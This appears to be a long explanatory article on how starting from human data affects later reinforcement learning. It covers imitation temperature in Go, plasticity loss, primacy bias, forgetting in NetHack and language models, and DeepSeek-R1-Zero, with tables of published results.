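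A good move that almost nobody plays is much harder for an imitator to find. If people play a move as rare as move 37 once in 10,000 times and some other move half the time, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the chance of an imitator playing the rare move to less than 1 in 25 million. So the low temperature that helps imitators outplay the people they learned from also makes them even less likely to play moves those people rarely play. Zhang and colleagues similarly write about their own result that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

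Longer strategies are a partial exception, because an imitator can combine popular choices in a way that people rarely do. Suppose a strategy requires 20 choices, and people make each one correctly 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Only about one attempt in 27,000 would get all 20 right, but a network that always makes the most popular choice would complete the strategy every time. If the most popular choice is wrong at even one step, the network will never complete it.

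## Primacy bias and loss of plasticity after pretraining

A program that starts by imitating people needs further training to replace popular moves with better ones. This training can be slow if the program rarely tries those better moves at first. But it might also try a good move often and still learn little from it, because long training on human games has made its network hard to change.

Researchers have described three problems with learning something new after earlier training: a generalization gap after a warm start, loss of plasticity, and primacy bias. Papers sometimes use these names interchangeably, but the original experiments measured different things. All three differ from forgetting, which is the loss of something already learned.

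### The original experiments

A warm start means starting from weights that earlier training produced, instead of random ones. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a network to classify half the images in a standard collection, then continued training it on the whole collection. They compared it with a network that started from random weights and trained only on the whole collection. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started network classified 51.7 per cent of new images correctly and the fresh one 56.2 per cent. The first half was a random sample of the collection, so its images weren't misleading, yet even a few passes through them somewhat reduced the network's later accuracy on new images.

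A network loses plasticity when it becomes less able to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last, about the same as a simple linear model's, even though the tasks didn't get harder.

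*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar decline in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed at every attempt, although its surroundings had stayed the same. The robot learned by trial and error, without demonstrations, so starting tabula rasa does not prevent loss of plasticity.

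Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) measured plasticity more directly in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. They paused training at intervals, copied the network, and trained the copy for 2,000 steps to produce randomly chosen outputs. In the case they plotted, copies from late in training learned more slowly than early ones but didn't level off at a worse result, which suggests that the loss of plasticity slowed that network's learning more than it limited the final result.

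Primacy bias is a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that harms later learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks on them 100,000 times, and then trained it normally. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million more steps. Another agent, trained with nine updates per step, performed poorly. A fresh agent given its recorded experience soon did well, so the experience was good enough to learn from, but the earlier agent's networks could no longer use it.

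Imitating human games loosely resembles the first stage of these experiments, because the network trains for a long time on fixed examples and then has to learn something different. But the first AlphaGo imitated about 30 million positions rather than 100 data points, and most of what it learned was useful for winning.

### Proposed causes

One suspected cause is inactive units. A unit that outputs zero for every input passes back no error signal, so its incoming weights stop changing. Dohare and colleagues counted the units that output zero for all of 2,000 sample images. In one set-up, up to a quarter of the units were inactive after 800 tasks.

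Large weights are another suspect because they can make training unstable. Researchers usually track the average absolute value of a network's weights.

A network's features can also collapse, meaning that many units come to carry nearly the same information. Dohare and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's output varies. It is calculated as

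exp(−Σ pᵢ · ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is direction i's share of the total. Four equally important directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97 per cent of the total and the others 1 per cent each, the effective rank is only 1.18.

None of these measures reliably predicts plasticity. Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents and compared plasticity with weight size, inactive units, and two kinds of rank. For each measure, they found one task where it rose with plasticity and another where it fell as plasticity rose. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge report similar exceptions in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026). In one of their models, the average weight shrank for a long stretch of training while the model got worse at learning a new language.

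Lyle and colleagues found better evidence for changes in curvature, which describes how the slope of the training error changes as the weights move. If the slope changes too sharply, an update can overshoot. In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) also attribute loss of plasticity to curvature, but they emphasise a loss of directions in which the error surface curves.

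"Lazy" training is a different idea. A network trains lazily if its outputs change while its internal features hardly move. Its behaviour then stays close to a linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f(x, θ) is the network's output for input x, and ∇f measures how that output responds to a small change in each weight. A lazy network can quickly learn distinctions that its existing features already make, but it has trouble learning those that need new features. A Go network whose features came from human games might therefore adapt well to familiar shapes but badly to shapes that people rarely create.

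A network in lazy training can still learn. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) presents evidence of a trade-off in which purely linear networks don't lose plasticity but can learn only linear representations.

### Imitating for too long

The closest test of starting from human data comes from language models that first imitate example answers and then train by reinforcement learning. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the length of the imitation stage, using a 4-billion-parameter model and a set of mathematics examples. It also tested a repair called Rejuvenation, which moves the over-trained weights halfway back to those of the base model and fully restores a small number of units. The scores are averages over eight tests.

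| Imitation stage | Score before reinforcement learning | Score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes through the examples | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then Rejuvenation | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The model trained longer by imitation was slightly better at first but ended up worse, so engineers who chose their starting point by its initial score would have picked the wrong model.

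However, the longer imitation also made the model extremely confident, so it rarely tried alternatives during reinforcement learning. Some of the smaller gain could therefore come from poor exploration rather than trouble learning. But the over-trained model's weights moved less overall even though its gradients, the signals that drive weight changes, were larger, perhaps because successive updates partly cancelled out. This suggests that the network did have trouble learning.

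Thirty-two passes is also a deliberately extreme amount of imitation. The experiment shows that too much can hurt, but it doesn't show that a moderate amount is worse than none.

### Nguyen and colleagues on primacy bias

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, asked whether pretraining itself causes primacy bias. They use the term for a model's reliance on features it learned in pretraining, which is broader than overfitting a few early experiences. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether each answer is right.

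They measured coverage by pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The score for a set of problems is the average of the scores for each problem. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1 per cent of the time. Its pass@1 is 25.5 per cent and its pass@128 is about 86 per cent. If training changes the two probabilities to 90 and 0.1 per cent, pass@1 rises to about 45 per cent but pass@128 falls to about 56 per cent, so the model is more reliable but has less coverage.

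#### The image experiment

Nguyen and colleagues pretrained a small network on images of handwritten digits, with the most common digit appearing about 16 times as often as the rarest. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for naming the digit correctly. The images in this second stage were mostly common digits, mostly rare ones, or an even mixture.

The pretrained network's coverage shrank when it practised on common digits or the even mixture. Practice on rare digits widened coverage at first, then narrowed it as the network forgot the common ones. Coverage did not shrink this way in networks that started from random weights. More skewed pretraining also made the network take longer to learn the rare digits and left more of its weights unchanged.

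This is direct evidence that a pretrained start can be worse than a random one. But the task is unusually favorable to a random start, because a random guess among the ten possible answers is right about one time in ten. In StarCraft II or Minecraft, where a random policy may never earn a reward, a pretrained start could easily do better. The pretrained network probably also seldom guessed rare digits, which would slow policy-gradient training even if its features were perfectly adaptable.

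#### The linearization test

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models train lazily, using six publicly released models and the weights each had started from. For each model, they put the change in weights into the linear approximation and compared the resulting word probabilities with those of the trained model. They measured the mismatch by KL divergence, which is the quantity used in a KL penalty and is zero when the probabilities are identical.

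The mismatch was between 0.04 and 0.125 for the four models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for the two trained to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning also changed the models' internal features much less than imitation did.

The test shows that reinforcement learning was lazy and left these models close to where they started, but it doesn't prove that pretraining had made them unable to move further. Imitation changed similar pretrained networks a great deal. A linear approximation also works for almost any network if the weights change little enough, and the released models differed in their data and training methods.

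#### Training on hard problems

Finally, Nguyen and colleagues divided a set of mathematics problems by difficulty and trained a separate copy of a model on each part. They left out problems that the model could not solve even after ordinary reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose substantially on the easy problems and barely on the hard ones. The table shows pass@128 on three other sets of problems for two models, each with about 3 billion parameters.

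| Model and training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen, all problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Qwen, easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Qwen, hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama, before training | 61.0% | 51.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama, all problems | 50.4% | 51.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama, hard problems | 57.8% | 51.6% | 89.1% |

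Training on hard problems preserved coverage better than training on the full set in all six comparisons. The evidence that it increased coverage is much weaker. Qwen gained about one point on one test and almost nothing on another, while Llama's coverage fell on two of the three tests. Each result comes from a single training run, so gains this small could be due to chance.

When Nguyen and colleagues extended Qwen's training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, its overall pass@k fell, but its pass@128 rose steadily on problems the original model had failed in every try. A second set of tries would solve a few such problems by luck, but wouldn't produce a steady rise. The model seems to have learned to solve new problems while forgetting some old ones. This could help explain why researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends what language models can do, since the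 overall score depends on how many easy problems a test contains.

Slow progress on hard problems can have causes other than primacy bias. The training method, GRPO, samples 16 answers to a problem and compares their rewards. If the model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of these groups contain no correct answer, so all 16 answers get the same reward and the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes shrinking coverage to interference between problems. Training mostly reinforces the problems that the model already solves, which makes it worse at the others.

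### Do larger networks avoid the problem?

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained small image networks first on pictures with random labels and then mostly on correctly labelled pictures. Narrow networks ended up much less accurate than equally narrow ones trained on correct labels from the start. This gap almost disappeared as the networks got wider.

The networks showed little sign of remembering the random labels, yet the narrow ones still learned the correct labels less well. An early stage of training can therefore limit what a network learns later, even after its visible effects are gone. If the same is true of game programs, starting from human data could still limit a program that no longer plays like a person.

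Harwani and Zheng got less encouraging results with language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Models that first trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish predicted English less well than models that trained on English throughout. But they had also trained on less English in total, which may account for part of the gap. The larger models were also trained on more data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size.

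Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, switching every 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). At intervals, they tested how quickly a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at this, but the larger ones declined later. Their fitted curve implies that the decline starts about 77 per cent later when a model's size doubles, so size helps with diminishing returns. Three smaller models also declined when all the languages were mixed together, which shows that the decline doesn't require abrupt changes of task.

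Pretraining also helped in some of these experiments. In the larger models, the first several rounds of training on other languages made Vietnamese easier to learn, and the decline began only after that. Ash and Adams likewise found that a warm start often helped when data for the second task was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful, although with dissimilar data sets it sometimes hurt regardless of the amount of data. Self-play can produce almost unlimited data, so by this reasoning a warm start is more likely to hurt a Go program than a robot with little practice time.

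### Remedies and what they cost

Nikishin and colleagues periodically reset part of the network, and sometimes all of it, to random weights. This raised their summary score on 26 Atari games from 0.38 to 0.48. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly, because the agent kept its recorded experience and could relearn from it. Deleting that record seriously harmed performance. A game program could use the same method to remove human preferences, but it would need stored games to relearn the useful ones.

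Resetting a language model to random weights would erase too much of what it learned in pretraining. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, showed that language models can suffer from heavy priming too. They trained one 200 times on a small batch of mathematics examples, and normal training on the rest of the data did not undo the damage. Their remedy repeatedly moves the weights part of the way back to the initial pretrained model. It also mixes old data with new, and imitation with learning from preferences. The combination improved results on several reasoning tests. But because the resets move the model back towards its pretrained state, they can only undo harm from later training. AlphaStar's exploiters had a similar limitation, because their resets returned them to weights learned by imitating humans.

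Rejuvenation also moves a model back towards an earlier state, in this case its state before imitation. In the table above, this lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.4, but reinforcement learning then more than made up the loss. When Liu, Liu and colleagues applied rejuvenation to the model with only two passes of imitation, the final average rose slightly, from 17.0 to 17.6. Scores on mathematics fell and scores on unrelated tests rose.

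Ash and Adams's gentler method, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little random noise. With a factor of 0.6, a warm-started network became as accurate as a fresh one and still trained faster. In a simple network, shrinking the weights keeps the outputs in the same order but makes their probabilities more even. For example, if a three-layer network without bias terms gives one of two moves a probability of 99 per cent, a factor of 0.6 reduces this to about 73 per cent. A policy treated this way would still rank the same human moves highest but would try others more often.

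A continual penalty on large weights also helped in many of Dohare and colleagues' experiments. But in the walking task, it kept the weights so small that the robot couldn't commit to good behaviour. They got better results by combining a slight penalty with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a tiny fraction of the least-used units. Resetting these units should erase little knowledge because they contribute little.

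Some remedies change the network's design. Lyle and colleagues got some of their best results from layer normalization, which keeps the signals within each layer on a similar scale, but Dohare and colleagues found that a different kind of normalization made plasticity loss worse. Adding capacity doesn't require erasing anything, but it takes more computing power and seems only to postpone the problem.

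Harwani and Zheng instead mixed some of the later data into training from the beginning. In their 1-billion-parameter models, replacing 30 per cent of updates with English examples improved the models' English without making them worse overall. A Go program could similarly include self-play games in its imitation stage. Training only on hard problems is even simpler, but in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments it eventually made the model forget how to solve easy ones.

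### Evidence from game programs

None of these experiments establishes a permanent limit. Some networks failed to recover before training ended, but longer training or a different method might have worked. The success of resets and shrinking also shows that much of the damage is reversible.

These studies also don't measure plasticity in a game program that started from human play, and the existing programs offer only indirect evidence. AlphaGo's first policy network improved greatly in one day of self-play after three weeks of imitation, so it retained some plasticity. OpenAI Five lost heavily to a version trained from scratch, but this is even weaker evidence because its old weights came from self-play rather than human play.

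Nikishin and colleagues' experiment with recorded experience suggests a direct test. Researchers could take a Go program that started from human games, wait until self-play stopped improving it, and train a new network on its recorded games. If the new network became stronger under the same training method, the old network's weights would be the likely problem. If it stopped at the same level, the games or the training method would be a more likely cause.

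## Forgetting human knowledge during reinforcement learning

A network that has become hard to change may keep human habits for too long, but a network can also change so readily that it loses what it learned from people before the program can use it.

Baker and colleagues faced this problem in Minecraft. Their policy had imitated people smelting iron, so it may have had some ability to smelt, but it had to complete many other steps first. While reinforcement learning was improving those steps, smelting earned no reward and the policy could forget how to do it. The researchers attribute the early stall in the run without a KL penalty to this kind of forgetting.

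### How training erases unused skills

Early in reinforcement learning, an agent reaches only some of the situations it will eventually face. Training adjusts its weights to improve its behaviour in those situations. The same weights also control its behaviour in situations it hasn't reached yet, so that behaviour changes too, with no reward to correct it. By the time the agent reaches them, it may have to relearn skills it first learned from human data.

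Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, illustrate this with a toy game. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It moves right with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(w · o + b)))

where w and b are its only weights, and o is −c on the way out and +c on the way back. It starts with weights trained only on the return trip.

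As an illustration, suppose c is 0.5 and both weights are zero when training on the return trip begins. Each update changes w in proportion to o, and b by the same amount whatever the direction of o. Once the agent moves left 98 per cent of the time on the return trip, w is −1.6 and b is −3.2. On the outward trip, it then moves right only 8 per cent of the time. If it trains on the outward trip until it moves right 98 per cent of the time, w becomes −4.16 and b becomes 1.92. It then moves left only 54 per cent of the time on the return trip, so it has lost nearly all of its original skill.

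The damage comes from b, which affects both trips in the same way. If c were 1, the agent would rely more on w, which distinguishes the trips, and the same training would leave the return skill intact. In the experiments, forgetting was worse when c was small. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent completed the outward trip less often and got less practice at returning.

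### NetHack and Montezuma's Revenge

Wołczyk and colleagues then tested much harder games, including NetHack, in which a player explores a dungeon whose levels are different every time. The starting policy had learned to imitate AutoAscend, a bot with handwritten rules, from 115 billion steps of play. The policy scored 5,218 points but rarely left the first level, so reinforcement learning initially gave it little practice on deeper levels.

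The team compared three ways of protecting the policy's skills. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most to the starting policy's behaviour. The other two methods penalise KL divergence from the starting policy, one in situations from recorded games and the other, called kickstarting, in situations the agent reaches during training.

| Training | Average NetHack score |
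|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | 776 |
| Imitation only | 5,218 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning without protection | 647 |
| Same, with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Same, with a penalty on recorded situations | 7,610 |
| Same, with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Without protection against forgetting, the agent ended up slightly worse than one that had started from random weights, but with kickstarting it doubled the score of the policy it started from. How much the starting weights helped therefore depended on the next stage of training.

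In Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues trained a policy only on Room 7 and later rooms, then had it play from the first room. As it learned the early rooms, it got worse at Room 7. It began to recover only when it reached that room again, after about 20 million steps, and never regained its original success rate. Adding the penalty on recorded situations preserved its skill in Room 7 and gave the best results.

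Kickstarting failed here because it also made the agent copy the starting policy in the early rooms, where that policy had never trained. It had worked in NetHack because the starting policy there already played the first level reasonably well. A penalty for departing from the starting policy can do harm in situations where that policy hasn't learned anything useful.

Neither starting policy learned from human players. These experiments show how an agent can lose useful skills it started with, and Baker and colleagues' Minecraft run suggests that an agent can also lose skills learned from people.

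### The drop when online training begins

Agents trained by offline reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded experience, often get much worse as soon as they start learning from their own actions. Forgetting is part of the problem, but wrong value estimates can trigger it.

An offline agent can't try an action that is missing from its records, so many methods give unfamiliar actions low values. *Cal-QL* (2023) examines one such method, whose values were far below the true ones and jumped when online training began. The agent lost its initial skill and needed a lot of practice to regain it. The paper proposes keeping the values on a realistic scale during offline training.

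Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* that this remedy was not enough when they discarded the recorded data before online training. In a simulated kitchen task, agents trained by two other methods fell to a success rate near zero and never recovered. The agent with realistic values recovered but hardly improved on its starting performance.

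To see why, consider how these agents learn values. They move the value Q of an action towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose a good action earns nothing immediately but leads to a situation truly worth 0.9. If the agent has never seen that situation and values it at 0.2, training pulls the value of the good action down towards 0.2. The low estimate then spreads to the actions before it. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral", and by the time the values recover, the policy may have lost its skills.

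The proposed solution is a short warm-up. The starting policy acts for 5,000 steps without changing and collects experience of the situations it actually reaches. Ordinary online reinforcement learning then begins with this experience and none of the old data. On a real robot inserting a block into a frame, this raised successes from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. A program that started from random weights but kept the same recorded data had no successes after 50 minutes.

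Starting from pure imitation creates a related problem because it provides no value estimates. In NetHack, Wołczyk and colleagues first trained the value estimate for 500 million steps with the rest of the network frozen. *Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2024) similarly freezes the policy for the first 200 episodes while the values adjust. *FORCE* (2026) uses a warm-up for robot models trained on recorded data, and warns that holding a policy too close to that data prevents necessary exploration.

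### Do language models forget less?

Language models seem to forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate example answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. At the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the model's other abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them considerably.

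*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found similar differences. The table shows its results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in percentage points. A negative loss means that other abilities improved slightly. The example answers came from a larger model.

| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
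| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Both teams attribute the difference to the fact that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own current answers. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that removing one made little difference in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model wrote new examples before each pass through the data, but it caused much more when all the examples came from the original model. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why even correct examples can do damage. In a simple model, learning the style of the examples also shifts decisions that were previously correct.

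Learning from one's own behaviour can't be enough to prevent forgetting, though, because the NetHack agent did that too and still forgot almost everything. The language models had at least 30 times as many parameters. They also trained mainly with GRPO, which needs no value network and so avoids the errors one can introduce. Either difference might explain their better results, but these experiments don't separate the two effects.

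Shenfeld and colleagues also found that forgetting grew with the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. The divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71 per cent in language models. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with safety and helpfulness scores falling as later training moved a model further from its starting point. But Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) concludes that KL divergence does not fully predict forgetting.

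Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier studies underestimated forgetting, partly because the models may have seen the studies' old tasks in pretraining. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which reads images and text, on five recent tasks in turn.

| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end |
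|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, another reinforcement learning method | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, which protects selected weights | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Models trained with reinforcement learning still forgot less than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but the losses were large. Across three model sizes, the KL penalty consistently reduced learning on new tasks without reliably improving the final result. Luo and colleagues point out that the penalty restrains the model on the current task, whereas forgetting happens on earlier ones. Their method, CPO, discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. As in Montezuma's Revenge, protection worked best when it targeted the old skill and left the agent free to learn elsewhere.

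### Protecting skills also protects habits

The tendency that preserves old skills can also preserve human habits. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when answers are simply right or wrong, policy-gradient training under certain conditions reaches the always-correct policy closest to the starting one. If the policy can represent any mixture of answers, it keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. Suppose a model starts by solving a problem in the usual way 30 per cent of the time and in an unusual way 0.03 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. After perfect training, it uses the usual way 99.9 per cent of the time. The reward gives it no incentive to explore the unusual way further, even if that way would be more useful on other problems.

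Explicit protection strengthens this effect. Wołczyk and colleagues warn that protection can stop a policy from improving if it starts out poor, and they leave open how to tell which behaviours to keep. This is difficult because a valuable skill can look just like a useless habit early in training. In NetHack, for example, one branch of the dungeon contains box-pushing puzzles that bring no immediate reward, so unprotected training neglected them, even though solving them unlocks equipment that matters much later.

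Stronger protection against forgetting can also reduce new learning. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting in language models but somewhat reduced new learning. With a weight of 0.001, the models learned the new task as well as models trained without the penalty and still forgot substantially less. At that weight, adding text similar to the original training data cut forgetting more than sevenfold, with no loss of new learning. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also finds that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and notes that models can generate approximate replacements for that data.

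### Relaxing the protection over time

One compromise is to protect the starting policy early in training and then gradually allow the agent to move away from it. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023) does this with Baker and colleagues' Minecraft model. The KL penalty starts with a weight of 0.1, which is multiplied by 0.999 at each iteration and so halves about every 700 iterations. The stated aim is to prevent early forgetting and later allow the agent to reach an optimal policy. *Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* instead reduces the share of recorded data in each update from 50 per cent to zero over 3,000 episodes.

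Neither schedule was tested against constant protection. The NetHack results suggest that fading may help, because the more successful kickstarting penalty halved about every 35,000 updates, while the penalty on recorded situations stayed constant. But the two penalties also applied in different situations, so the fading may not explain the difference. AlphaStar's KL penalty lasted throughout its reinforcement learning, so it provides no evidence about relaxing a penalty.

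Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that relaxing protection helps. Keeping the recorded data prevented the initial collapse but slowed later learning. On three tasks, agents that kept the data after offline training did worse than agents that used the same data but started from random weights. After a warm-up, agents that switched to ordinary reinforcement learning learned much faster than agents that continued to give unfamiliar actions low values. This supports briefly protecting what an agent starts with and then dropping the restrictions, though the restrictions in this study were not penalties for departing from human play.

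Whether such a schedule works could depend on its timing. All of these schedules follow how long the agent has trained, regardless of what it has learned to reach. In Montezuma's Revenge, a penalty that faded away within 10 million steps would have left the agent's skill in Room 7 unprotected for another 10 million steps before the agent needed it. It may be safer to keep protecting a skill until the agent uses it often enough for the reward to maintain it.

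## Language models that start from human text

Language models that solve mathematics problems usually train in the same order as AlphaGo, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue that reinforcement learning from random weights would be exceptionally hard for a language model, but that learning from human demonstrations may also keep it from exploring better strategies. Their example is AlphaGo, which started from human games, and AlphaGo Zero, which did not. AlphaGo Master weakens that example, because it also started from human games and came much closer to Zero's strength than AlphaGo Lee did.

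### Where the analogy with Go holds

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. This is imitation learning, since people wrote most of the text. The resulting base model has a human prior over words, much as AlphaGo's first policy network had a human prior over moves.

Engineers then fine-tune many base models on worked solutions, which show the reasoning as well as the answer. This resembles AlphaGo's imitation stage more than pretraining does, because every example demonstrates the task itself. It also gives the model a second start from human data, though the human influence can be indirect because another language model has often written the solutions.

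A KL penalty can also anchor a language model to its starting policy, as it did for AlphaStar. In training for mathematics, this anchor is often weak or missing. DeepSeek gave the penalty a weight of only 0.001 for its reasoning models and replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so the anchor moved with the model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) left the penalty out of its main training runs. When the researchers added it with a weight of 0.001, the model's average success hardly changed, but there were far fewer problems that it solved at least once in 128 tries. This is surprising because a penalty for moving away from the base model should help preserve its variety.

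### Where the analogy breaks down

In practice, a language model has to learn a good deal of human language before it can learn anything from a reward for correct answers. With random weights, it can't make sense of a mathematics problem that people have stated in words, whereas a Go program with random weights can play legal moves because its designers give it the board and the rules.

A language model also has far more possible outputs than Go has games. With about 250 legal moves at each of 150 turns, Go has roughly 10^360 possible games. A model that chooses from 100,000 tokens can produce 10^500 different answers of only 100 tokens, and reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. Nearly all of these answers are gibberish. Random play in Go produces some useful rewards, but random text would almost never solve a problem. Pretraining provides the coverage that an efficient search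 needs, at least in the setting that Foster and colleagues analysed.

Human text covers many fields and includes rules, textbooks, arguments about which methods work, and mistakes followed by corrections. A model trained on it can therefore depart from the habits of one field by borrowing a method from another, while still using only what it learned from people. A Go network trained only on game records has no other field to borrow from. Text also contains some of the reasoning that game records lack, although people tend to publish their finished solutions and leave out the failed attempts.

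All this makes it very hard to build a language-model equivalent of AlphaGo Zero, though some companies now propose training without human data. Most experiments keep pretraining and change only the training that follows.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known of these experiments, in which DeepSeek took DeepSeek-R1-Zero straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without training it on worked solutions in between. DeepSeek hypothesized that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". It also argued that the solutions people write often omit the steps where they check or reconsider their work, so a model that imitates those solutions may not learn to take these steps.

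DeepSeek asked the model to write out its reasoning and then give an answer, but did not tell it how to reason. It trained the model with GRPO, using simple rules to check whether each final answer was correct and in the right format.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 per cent, well above the average human competitor's score. The model also gradually wrote longer answers, in which it checked its work more often and tried alternative approaches.

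R1-Zero therefore did not need worked solutions to become very good at competition mathematics. But it started from a base model that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek had first tried the same approach with base models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger base models improved substantially.

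The base model may even have been trained on some machine-written reasoning. DeepSeek found that the web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero could have learned some of its methods from them. DeepSeek therefore ran a similar experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3 per cent on AIME, compared with 7.9 per cent for the version that its developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Long reasoning can therefore develop without examples from an earlier reasoning model. Since this model had only 7 billion parameters, the earlier failures of small models probably depended on what those models had learned as well as on their size.

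### Why human examples returned in R1

DeepSeek brought human examples back for its next model, R1, mainly to make it more pleasant to use. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model was weak at tasks such as writing.

DeepSeek took the new examples from correct solutions that R1-Zero had written, not from human mathematicians. Human annotators rewrote some of these solutions in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original base model on a few thousand of these examples before starting reinforcement learning again. The examples combined a human style with methods that R1-Zero had learned. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond "the limitations of current human priors".

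| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the rewritten examples | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

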